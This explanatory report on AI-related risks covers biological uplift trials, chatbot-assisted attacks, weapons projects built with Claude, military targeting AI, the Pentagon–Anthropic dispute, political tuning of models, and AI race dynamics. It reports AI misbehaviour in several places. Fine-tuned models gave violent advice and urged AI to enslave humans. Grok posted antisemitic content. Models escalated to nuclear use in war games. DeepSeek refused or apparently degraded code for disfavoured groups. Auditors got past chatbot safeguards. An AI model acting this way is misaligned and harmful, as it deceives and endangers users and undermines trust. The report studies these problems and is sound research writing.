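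Early trials were small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 trial in which 15 teams planned a biological attack, and AI made no significant difference. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which employees with no laboratory experience tried a basic procedure. The group using AI tended to do better, but each group had only five people, so the difference could easily have been due to chance.

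AI has much larger effects on work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 novices answered difficult biology questions or did long programming tasks, and those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. Models have also begun to beat specialists. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

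The largest laboratory trial found far less. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on an experiment run by the research organisation Active Site in the summer of 2025. Active Site recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Of these, 76 could use the internet but not AI, and 77 could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. They all worked alone, without instructions, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

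Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6.

Other measures favoured AI slightly. In the AI group, 68.8 percent kept a cell culture growing, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected more. They predicted that 27 percent of people with AI would complete the core tasks, compared with 12 percent without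 it.

### Why good answers may not become working experiments

Experts write the questions in most biology tests, so the questions already contain the relevant facts in the right technical terms. A novice whose experiment has failed may not know which facts matter, and can't easily tell a good answer from a bad one. Hong and colleagues think this explains part of the gap. The people who used AI most did no better than the rest of the AI group on the one task where the researchers could check. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because it's easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone.

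An attack also has many stages, and AI may help with only some of them. As an invented example, suppose an attack has five stages and a group has a 30 percent chance of getting through each. Its chance of completing all five is about 0.24 percent. If AI doubles the chance at three stages that are mostly planning, the total rises eightfold to about 1.9 percent, and the group would still fail 98 times in 100. How dangerous this is depends on how many groups try and how many people one success would kill.

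Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, so the trial left out some of the hardest stages. But a determined group might have years instead of eight weeks, and might recruit a trained scientist. That would narrow the gap between means and motive that Carpenter and colleagues describe, even without AI.

Some biologists think that people rely too much on the difficulty of laboratory work to prevent misuse. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational skills. The Active Site results partly support them. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, a task the researchers had expected to be hard, but hardly anyone finished the whole sequence.

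### Stronger models

The trial used models from mid-2025, so its result may already be out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice, including the wrong materials and the wrong method. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. So part of what looked like the participants' lack of manual skill was a weakness in the models, and that weakness is shrinking.

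Anthropic ran two trials of written planning with a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, before releasing it to selected users in 2026. In one, biologists planned a difficult piece of virology. Those with the model scored 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.37 for those who had only the internet. Their plans averaged 4.3 critical failures, fewer than plans made with either earlier model, but plans made with Opus 4.6 averaged more failures (6.6) than those made with the older Opus 4.5 (5.6). Nobody produced a complete plan. In the other trial, on a catastrophic scenario, assessors found no plan that was both likely to succeed and greatly improved by AI.

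In November 2026, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* described a trial with a different comparison. Novices planned a hypothetical biological project with either Beam, the company's new model, or Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. The differences weren't statistically significant. Reflection has begun early laboratory trials for more capable models. Comparing a new model with an existing one is a fair way to judge what one release adds, but it can miss how small increases add up across releases. If five releases in a row each raise a novice's chance of success by 20 percent over the previous release, every developer can call its own increase small, even though the chance has grown about two and a half times.

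In 2025, Anthropic was sure that its strongest models would give a sophisticated user little help. It can no longer be sure, so it now restricts a wide range of biology questions on them. Its five biological misuse cases all involve working scientists, some with links to state or military institutes, and it doesn't claim that they meant harm. One researcher, who was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals, could get help only from weak models, which mostly did clerical work. Another customer had Opus 5 draft an entire grant application, in about an hour, for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. These people already had laboratories and training, so they were more likely to be able to use a model's good advice than the novices in the Active Site trial. A laboratory trial with experienced scientists would therefore be more informative than another with beginners.

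Better laboratory performance does not necessarily raise the danger proportionally. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. That increase would still be serious, because such an outbreak could kill millions.

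### Attacks so far, and the first major one

Some attackers have already used chatbots to prepare. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the man behind a vehicle explosion in Las Vegas in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT for guidance, and a 16-year-old in Finland spent months refining a plan with a chatbot before stabbing three classmates. Both attacks used familiar methods, and neither was more severe than attacks people had carried out without chatbots. The chatbots may have made these two attacks more likely or better planned, but investigators can't know what would have happened otherwise.

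According to an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt, and many of the feared uses of AI remain hypothetical. This suggests that current patterns will continue. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* also forecasts effects that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important. However, terrorists' historical preferences are stronger evidence against their adopting exotic weapons than against their adopting AI, because a chatbot is also cheap, accessible and easy to adapt.

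The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested how much the main chatbots would help someone plan an attack. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reported in November that investigators had randomly assigned each of Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini to one of two scenarios the previous April, a homemade bomb or an attack on the electricity grid. Within 12 hours they had got past the safeguards of all four and obtained plans that they judged feasible after consulting a bomb-squad commander and other sources. The office did not disclose which chatbot produced which result. The companies said they had improved their safeguards since the test.

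The audit is good evidence that safeguards on leading models failed against fairly ordinary attempts in spring 2026. It doesn't measure how much the models added, because no second team tried the same task with only a search engine. The investigators also tested each chatbot only once, and as professionals they may have recognised useful answers that an angry teenager would miss.

In October 2026, the Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* by Stephen Casper and colleagues. A pre-mortem assumes that something has gone wrong and works back to the causes. The paper examines which mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. It describes two hypothetical attacks and ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first real one may occur.

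A decade without an attack would not refute any prediction about how one would be carried out. Investigators could check these predictions only after an attack, and a single attack is a weak test. The predictions are still useful beforehand because they help people set priorities. For instance, a government that expects attackers to use a downloaded model has a reason to fund controls on materials, since no company could ban the attackers' accounts.

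Political conflict could also increase this risk. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) considers how wars that don't directly involve the great powers would affect the number, success and severity of terrorist attempts, and rates each effect by judgement. It concludes that more such wars would probably increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, mainly because attempts would succeed more often as AI capabilities spread to armed groups and AI helped them plan.

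### Weapons programmes that used Claude

Anthropic's report from September 2026 has six cases involving conventional weapons.

| Where | What the users had Claude do | How far they got |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Yemen | Write guidance software for rockets and missiles | One test launch, which seems to have failed |
| China | Draft a specification and a proposal of over 200 pages for a defence against torpedoes | Documents and parts of the software |
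| Russia | Write software for a swarm of attack drones | Simulations, and code loaded onto real hardware |
| China | Build software for planning attacks on air defences | Twelve versions, with targets in Taiwan as the default scenario |
| Russia | Find ways to buy restricted European goods through other countries | Requests to suppliers and tender documents |
| China | Research foreign microwave weapons and their suppliers | Briefings intended for senior officials |

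In the four cases of weapons development, the users already had the expertise and hardware, and they used Claude to do the work of additional engineers and clerks. The group in Yemen gave several copies of Claude separate jobs. This group most resembles the violent groups in the uplift trials, but it had territory, equipment and a rocket, and its attempt to fire the rocket still failed. Anthropic banned the group's accounts, but by then the group had built simulation tools that work without Claude.

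The Russian drone project is the clearest example of how restraint can disappear. Its developers, probably freelancers, designed the drones to choose and attack targets, including people, without anyone's approval. Anthropic has no evidence that anyone used these drones in combat. The design did not require a frontier model on board, since a small language model was to control the drones' behaviour.

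### AI in recent wars

The war in Ukraine offers the best evidence that AI can make a weapon more effective. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Kateryna Bondar, 2025) reports that drones steering themselves to the target hit it 70 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 percent for drones that depend on a pilot's signal. An army therefore needs one or two drones for each hit instead of about seven. A higher hit rate doesn't by itself mean more harm, because both sides are developing the technology and it also helps a country defend itself against invasion.

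The war in Gaza shows how speed and error can make military AI dangerous. Yuval Abraham's investigation for +972 Magazine, *'Lavender'* (2024), cites six Israeli intelligence officers who said that an AI system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, despite knowing that the system was wrong in roughly 10 percent of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database that helps analysts compare sources.

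If the officers' account is right, one person spending 20 seconds on each name could have checked all 37,000 in about 26 eight-hour days. At an hour per name, it would have taken about 18 years. An error rate of 10 percent would mean 3,700 people were wrongly marked, and half that rate would still mean 1,850. People decided to allow 20 seconds per name under political and military pressure. A better model would have reduced the errors, but it might also have made commanders more willing to skip the checks.

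### Simulated crises

Researchers can't experiment on real nuclear crises, so they have tested how models act in simulated ones. Kenneth Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear states. On each turn a model announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ, so it could bluff. In 95 percent of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear attacks were rare, but no model ever chose to give way. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a time limit but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

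These results are a good reason not to give such models authority over weapons, but a weak basis for predicting a war. Nothing real was at stake, and the models may have treated the crisis as a game to win. No human leaders played the same games, so we can't tell whether people would have done better. An earlier study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparter and colleagues, 2024), compared models with 214 national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts broadly agreed, but there were significant differences in the actions they chose. Governments are also much more likely to use AI for advice than to give it control of weapons. An official can reject advice, but might not with only ten minutes to decide. Payne did not compare weaker and stronger versions of the same model, so his games can't show whether greater capability makes escalation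 more likely.

### Lower standards for military AI

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that national-security aims are weakening the standards for AI. Like Murray and colleagues, they object that general-purpose AI has no accepted limit on the risk of serious failure, unlike nuclear plants or military aircraft. They say AI companies and some safety organisations have instead used vaguer tests of their own, and have justified adopting military AI quickly by talking about an arms race and speculative existential risks. They call this "safety revisionism" and think it will harm the countries that practise it, because an unreliable or compromised model also endangers their own troops and infrastructure.

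Khlaaf and West's argument is about how institutions set standards, and they don't count accidents. It is persuasive about the size of the gap. A model that recognises targets correctly 99 percent of the time would do very well on most AI tests, but it would make 100 mistakes in 10,000 decisions. A defence official could answer that waiting is also risky if an enemy doesn't wait, and that methods designed for aircraft parts may never fit a language model. If the methods don't fit, Khlaaf and West's position implies that the model shouldn't make life-and-death decisions. On their account, political motives increase the danger even if capability stays the same, because they lead governments to accept systems they would otherwise reject.

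### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the AI developer Anthropic, whose models the US military was already using, asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused because it wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. It then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of the company's products in defence work.

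Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models aren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement. On surveillance, he said that the law had not kept up with AI, which can build a detailed picture of anyone's life from records that the government may legally buy. The digital rights group EFF (2026) also objected that the Pentagon was demanding uses that Anthropic had not designed its technology for.

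Pentagon officials said they had no interest in either use, that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal, and that a supplier should not decide how the military operates. This argument has merit, because voters can remove a government but not a company's board, and a commander can't negotiate over terms of service during an operation. In court, the government also argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models after delivery was itself a security risk.

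In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on September 25, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's security argument. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

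The dispute shows that a government can make a safety limit expensive for the company that sets it, which gives other suppliers a reason not to set one. It is not evidence that anyone has used Claude to kill without human approval. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within days of the break, so the military kept access to a frontier model. A law on autonomous weapons and surveillance would bind every supplier equally and meet the Pentagon's objection to a private company writing the rules.

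## Checking models that are tuned to a political line

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about what a customer may do with a model, whereas tuning a model to a political line affects everyone who uses it. Such tuning could mislead people on political questions and make the model less safe at tasks unrelated to politics.

### How an owner gives a model a slant

A model's political slant can begin with the choice of training data. A model trained mostly on one country's newspapers will probably repeat their assumptions, and an owner can leave out texts that challenge those assumptions. Developers then fine-tune the model, or train it further on a smaller set of example answers. They also write standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, and they can change these in minutes. Filters are separate programs that block a question or delete an answer, often because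 it contains a forbidden word.

Fine-tuning seems to strongly affect the political slant that users see. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared three families of models before and after fine-tuning and found that the partisan pattern in their answers came mainly from the fine-tuning. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) examined the internals of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and found that fine-tuning had made its answers balanced but left its internal representation of partisanship intact, so someone could bring the slant back. Doing so may take little work, since *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) reports that two to three dozen examples can shift a model's political stance.

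A downloaded model runs without the owner's filters but keeps its fine-tuning. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports tests by the security company CrowdStrike on a downloaded copy of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model. Even without an outside filter, the model refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. It often worked out a detailed plan in its reasoning before refusing.

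### Measuring slant without an agreed centre

A model's answers to a political questionnaire can change with the wording of a question or the order of the options. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) tested models less directly, by asking 19 of them to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, without mentioning politics or opinions. In a new conversation, each model then rated how favourable its own description was, from very negative to very positive. The researchers had tagged each figure with political positions, such as support for the European Union, so they could compare average ratings by position.

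The clearest contrast was between American models answering in English and Chinese models answering in Chinese. The American models were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favourable than xAI's Grok to figures associated with progressive values, and Baidu's model was closer to Chinese official positions than Alibaba's.

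Buyl and colleagues didn't try to identify the causes, and the models they tested date from 2024. Each model also rated its own text, so if a model rated a flattering description as neutral, the results would understate its slant.

They compared models only with one another, because they doubt that anyone can define a neutral position. In an experiment described below, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on economics answers they had written to be balanced, and the model moved to the right. Without a neutral reference point, we can't tell whether the answers leaned right or GPT-4.1 had started on the left. Asking users doesn't solve the problem. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* cites research in which people took a slant they shared as a sign of objectivity.

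Facts provide a firmer baseline for detecting political tuning. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on requests involving 50 accurate claims critical of China, such as the claim that the military violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, and on harmless comparison requests. A model that avoids the claims about China but handles other political topics is filtering by subject, while one that avoids both may just be cautious. Ten of the models treated the two kinds of request similarly. Claude Opus 5 complied with 83 percent of the requests about China and only 70 percent of the comparison requests, so its refusals reflected general caution.

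Counting refusals is not enough, however, because a model can also answer with propaganda. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), human reviewers checked four models' Chinese-language answers to sensitive questions and found propaganda framing in 94 percent of the answers from Alibaba's Qwen and 78 percent of DeepSeek's. An auditor who counted only refusals would have recorded most of these answers as cooperative. Another model, GLM-Z1, answered all 32 sensitive questions accurately in English but refused to discuss Tiananmen in Chinese. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) also reports that Chinese models tend to deflect in Chinese and refuse openly in English, so English-only tests will miss much of the filtering.

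### What governments require, and why

China requires a political line by law. Under its interim rules for generative AI, services must "adhere to core socialist values" and may not produce content that could incite subversion, endanger national security or undermine national unity. Human Rights in China, an advocacy group, objects that the same rules restrict discussion of Tiananmen, Tibet and the Uyghurs, including for users abroad.

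The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST, has measured how often some Chinese models repeat Chinese Communist Party narratives. Its September 2025 report, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives as the American models did. The rates were still fairly low. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* puts them at 5 percent of English answers and 12 percent of Chinese answers for DeepSeek V3.1. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, which used a larger set of questions, Moonshot's model agreed with about 26 percent of party talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English.

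CAISI did this work because President Trump's AI Action Plan required it to study Chinese models, including for "malign foreign influence". The Commerce Secretary used the DeepSeek results to argue that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The evaluators worked for a government that wanted American models to win, but the gap between Chinese and English answers fits what other researchers found.

A model's slant can also vary by language in disputes that don't involve China. In an audit of six models on the war in Ukraine, described by the fact-checking site StopFake, DeepSeek's answers in English and Ukrainian were largely accurate, but several of its answers in Russian endorsed Kremlin positions. Chinese content rules don't obviously explain this. The model may have learned from Russian-language texts that take the Kremlin's view.

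In July 2025 Trump signed an order on "woke AI", which allows federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) states that ideological bias can distort the quality and accuracy of a model's answers, and names diversity, equity and inclusion as one of the most destructive examples. According to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), the order also advises the government to be hesitant about regulating private models. According to ETO AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), developers' main duty is not to intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers. National security systems can be exempt.

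The American order is much narrower than the Chinese rules, since a company that ignores it loses federal customers but can still sell to everyone else. But a company that sells one model to everybody might retune it for all users to keep its federal contracts. A commentary from the think tank Brookings argues that Trump's orders politicise AI. Buyl and colleagues warned in 2024 that governments could abuse neutrality rules because nobody can define neutrality. They preferred to make developers disclose the choices that shape a model's views. A government that names one ideology as the problem has made that abuse easier, whatever its intentions.

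### Grok in July 2025

Owners can change a model's line without any law. Over the July 4 weekend in 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI updated the public instructions for its chatbot Grok, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler on the social network X, as Czopek (2025) describes in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*

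xAI blamed a technical mistake, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The company said a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 brought back old instructions, which changed how Grok interpreted users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which let people manipulate it. The company removed the old code and published the new instructions.

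These explanations could all be true, but none of them shows how much the instruction about political incorrectness contributed. To find out, xAI would have to run the same model on the same posts, removing one instruction at a time. The episode is better evidence of how quickly a chatbot's public behavior can change, since a few lines of text altered it for most of a day.

A week later xAI described another fault, in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. When users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it searched for what Musk or xAI had said in order to match the company's view. xAI attributed this to the model's own reasoning about who had made it. An owner's politics can therefore reach users without anyone ordering it, and an auditor who read only the standing instructions would find nothing wrong. The company changed those instructions to stop this behavior.

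### Whether DeepSeek writes worse code for China's opponents

CrowdStrike's study is the best-known evidence that a political line can damage a model's unrelated work. The company gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks and varied only a phrase about who the code was for, such as a financial institution based in Tibet. It tried 121 versions of the phrase and ran each task five times with each version. Another AI rated the security of the code. It identified vulnerable code with 91 percent accuracy when checked against a human's ratings of 85 answers.

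Without any such phrase, 19 percent of the answers had serious flaws. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2 percent did, or 68 of 250 answers, compared with the 48 or so we would expect at the 19 percent rate. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 percent, though its own figures give 43 percent. If the answers were independent, a gap that large would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time, so we should expect three or four such gaps, in one direction or the other, among 120 comparisons. The stronger evidence is that mentions of Falun Gong, the Uyghurs and Tibet all led to significantly worse code, since random gaps wouldn't cluster on those subjects.

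Even so, Chinese politics may not be the whole explanation. *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that CrowdStrike also found nearly twice as many flaws in code for the Islamic State. The model may write worse code for any group its training presents as bad. CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably didn't deliberately teach the model to write insecure code, and acknowledges that it can't identify the cause. CrowdStrike also sells security products, so it benefits when customers worry about AI-written code.

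An independent attempt to reproduce the result failed. In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, the forum user gersonkroiz reports testing two of the phrases on 20 tasks, five times each, and then on 282 samples from a standard security test. The phrases made no noticeable difference. But 100 answers per phrase are too few to detect an eight-point gap reliably, and about 85 percent of the answers in the first test were insecure even without the phrases, which left little room for them to get worse. The team also had no security background and lacked details of CrowdStrike's method. The failure is a good reason to treat the original finding as unconfirmed, but not to reject it.

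The consulting company Booz Allen tested newer models in May 2026, and its results partly support CrowdStrike's. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* reports that three of four Chinese models wrote less secure code when the customer seemed to be the US government. Qwen3-Coder produced about 130 percent more flaws in one test, while the changes for DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5 were smaller. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest overall vulnerability score of all five models, including the American one. So a Chinese model can refuse politically sensitive requests and still write relatively secure code.

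Booz Allen found no evidence of deliberate sabotage. According to its technical appendix, *What's in America's Code?*, it scored only 1,016 of 3,389 test runs for flaws because of refusals by the models. If models refused some kinds of task more often for one customer than for another, comparing the remaining tasks wasn't fair. Booz Allen also sells AI evaluation and government technology services, and it recommends that the government block Chinese models.

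CAISI's results are another reason to doubt a simple link between censorship and poor security. DeepSeek's models were far easier than American ones to trick into following malicious instructions, but the DeepSeek version that resisted best, R1-0528, was also the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. Although a handful of models is too few to settle the question, weak safety training is a likelier explanation for the overall gap than political training.

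### Emergent misalignment

CrowdStrike suggested that its result might be a case of emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one harmful thing makes it behave badly in general. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found this effect by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. According to Nature Asia's summary, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20 percent of a set of unrelated questions, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some of these answers recommended that AI enslave humanity, and others gave violent advice.

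The cause seems to be what the examples imply about the assistant. In the team's first paper, *Emergent Misalignment*, adding a harmless reason for the insecure code, such as a class on security, prevented the effect. Plausibly, a model trained to deceive users about code learns to act like a malicious assistant in other situations too. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the same effect after training on wrong advice about health, law or money. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice.

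Political training could cause wider damage this way. If a developer trains a model to mislead people about Tiananmen, the model might learn that misleading people is acceptable in general. But the experiments used examples that harm the user, and most political slant isn't like that. A model that praises low taxes or free health care hasn't deceived anyone about its work. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) also found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. It appeared late in training, and developers could often avoid it by stopping sooner.

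Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) ran the closest test of ordinary political slant in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with answers that leaned left or right but were factually defensible, contained no slurs and didn't mention parties or politicians. The models then shifted in the direction of their training answers on criminal justice, the environment and even holidays. The team also asked 85 leading questions meant to draw out hard-right views and 85 meant to draw out hard-left views, and rated how extreme the answers were on a scale from 0 to 1.

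| Model | Hard-right questions | Hard-left questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4.1 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Trained on right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Trained on left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |

Both models became more extreme on both sets of questions. If only its slant had changed, we would expect the right-leaning model to resist hard-left questions, so the training may also have weakened its caution. The right-leaning model defended claims about race that the original model would have rejected, and the left-leaning one argued that redistributing power usually takes violence or a credible threat of it. Nearly all the models in the study did about as well at mathematics as before the training, so ordinary capability tests would not reveal the change.

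These results are worrying, but they concern political opinions and leading questions. Graham and colleagues didn't find that training a model on slanted economics makes it sabotage code or deceive its users. The effect was also smaller in Gemma-3, an open model, and mixing in ordinary training data reduced it.

A company can shift a model's politics by accident. Training GPT-4.1 on 50 answers to workplace questions, written in the style of a human resources consultant, moved it about 90 percent as far left as training on left-leaning economics did. The American order forbids intentional slant, so it might not cover a developer who did this without noticing.

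### What greater capability adds

A more capable model may attract more users, and a slant does more harm when it reaches more people. Suppose a weak model misleads people in 12 percent of a million political conversations, and a stronger one does so in 5 percent of 10 million. The stronger model is less slanted, but it misleads people in 500,000 conversations, compared with 120,000 for the weak one. Popularity doesn't depend only on capability. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000 percent between January and September 2025. Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it came out that November, but after a month it had only a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek-R1 had at the same age.

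CAISI's figures don't suggest that the slant itself grows with capability. On the same questions in Chinese, Kimi K2 Thinking scored about the same as the older and generally weaker R1-0528. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a May 2026 report on a stronger model, covers capability and cost but gives no censorship score. But emergent misalignment may grow with capability, since Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible to it.

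Users' trust in a model could matter more than how many people it reaches. Someone who gets good answers about tax forms and medicine for a year has some reason to believe the same model about a border dispute. But covert persuasion barely changed attitudes in the eight-week test, so an occasional slant may have little effect on any one person. It could have more effect on a question users know nothing about, or where one model supplies most of the answers in a language. Buyl and colleagues wanted regulators to prevent monopolies for this reason.

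In government, a slant can do harm without changing public opinion, because an official may act on a single answer. In *Hawkish AI?*, Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan tested DeepSeek on more than 400 international crises and found that it tended to choose more aggressive responses than GPT-4o did. Google's Gemini and a small version of Meta's Llama showed a similar tendency, so a ministry that avoided Chinese models wouldn't necessarily avoid the problem. Governments will probably also give more capable models more work, including writing code that nobody reads closely.

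A known political line is easier to check than a secret loyalty. NIST has agreed to help the federal government's purchasing agency evaluate AI before buying it. Its testers could ask a model the same questions in several languages and give it coding tasks that differ only in the customer's name. They would need about 400 answers for each customer to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the share of flawed code from 19 to 27 percent. A buyer who tried each task once would probably miss it.

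## Judging whether political rivalry makes loss of control more likely

The usual argument for a link between politics and loss of control is that checks like these take time, and a developer that fears losing to a rival may skip them. A government or company that would accept some danger to stop its rival from winning spends less on testing, security and alignment research, which tries to make models pursue the aims their developers intended. The rival notices and does the same. As systems become more capable, a badly tested one can do more harm.

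The expert panel estimated the risks from competition and misalignment separately, so its figures can't show how much the first contributes to the second.

### A race that leaves both teams worse off

The best-known model of this process comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, meaning its skill at building AI, and chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its position in the race is:

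*score = capability − safety*

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI then works as intended with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 therefore has a 30 percent chance of causing one.

All the teams have the same level of enmity toward one another, measured from 0 to 1. At 0, a team doesn't mind who builds the AI, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum. If the maximum is high, differences in capability usually decide the race, so a team gains little by cutting safety. If it is low, a small cut in safety can change who wins.

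Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 1, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is. If both choose complete safety, each has a 50 percent chance of winning and there is no disaster. But if one team cuts its safety from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 percent, and its chance of winning without a disaster rises to 53.6 percent. The other team has the same incentive, so both keep cutting until their safety reaches 0.5. At that point, a further cut to 0.4 would lower a team's chance of a safe win from 25 percent to 23.8 percent. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. The risk of disaster is now 50 percent, and each team is half as likely to win safely as it was under complete safety.

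For teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, the general result is:

*safety = maximum capability ÷ (enmity × number of teams)*

Safety can't go above 1. Armstrong and colleagues give similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know every team's capability. The table shows results from all three formulas, and each row after the first changes one feature of the two-team example.

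| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, maximum capability 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity falls to 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams instead of two | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Maximum capability rises to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The least intuitive result is that information makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has to take risks to have any chance of winning. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, so a leader with a close rival takes large risks. Two random teams in the first row are a third of a point apart on average, so the average safety level is a third.

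Adding teams usually raises the risk. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. At an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 6, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 2.1 percent to 0.5 percent.

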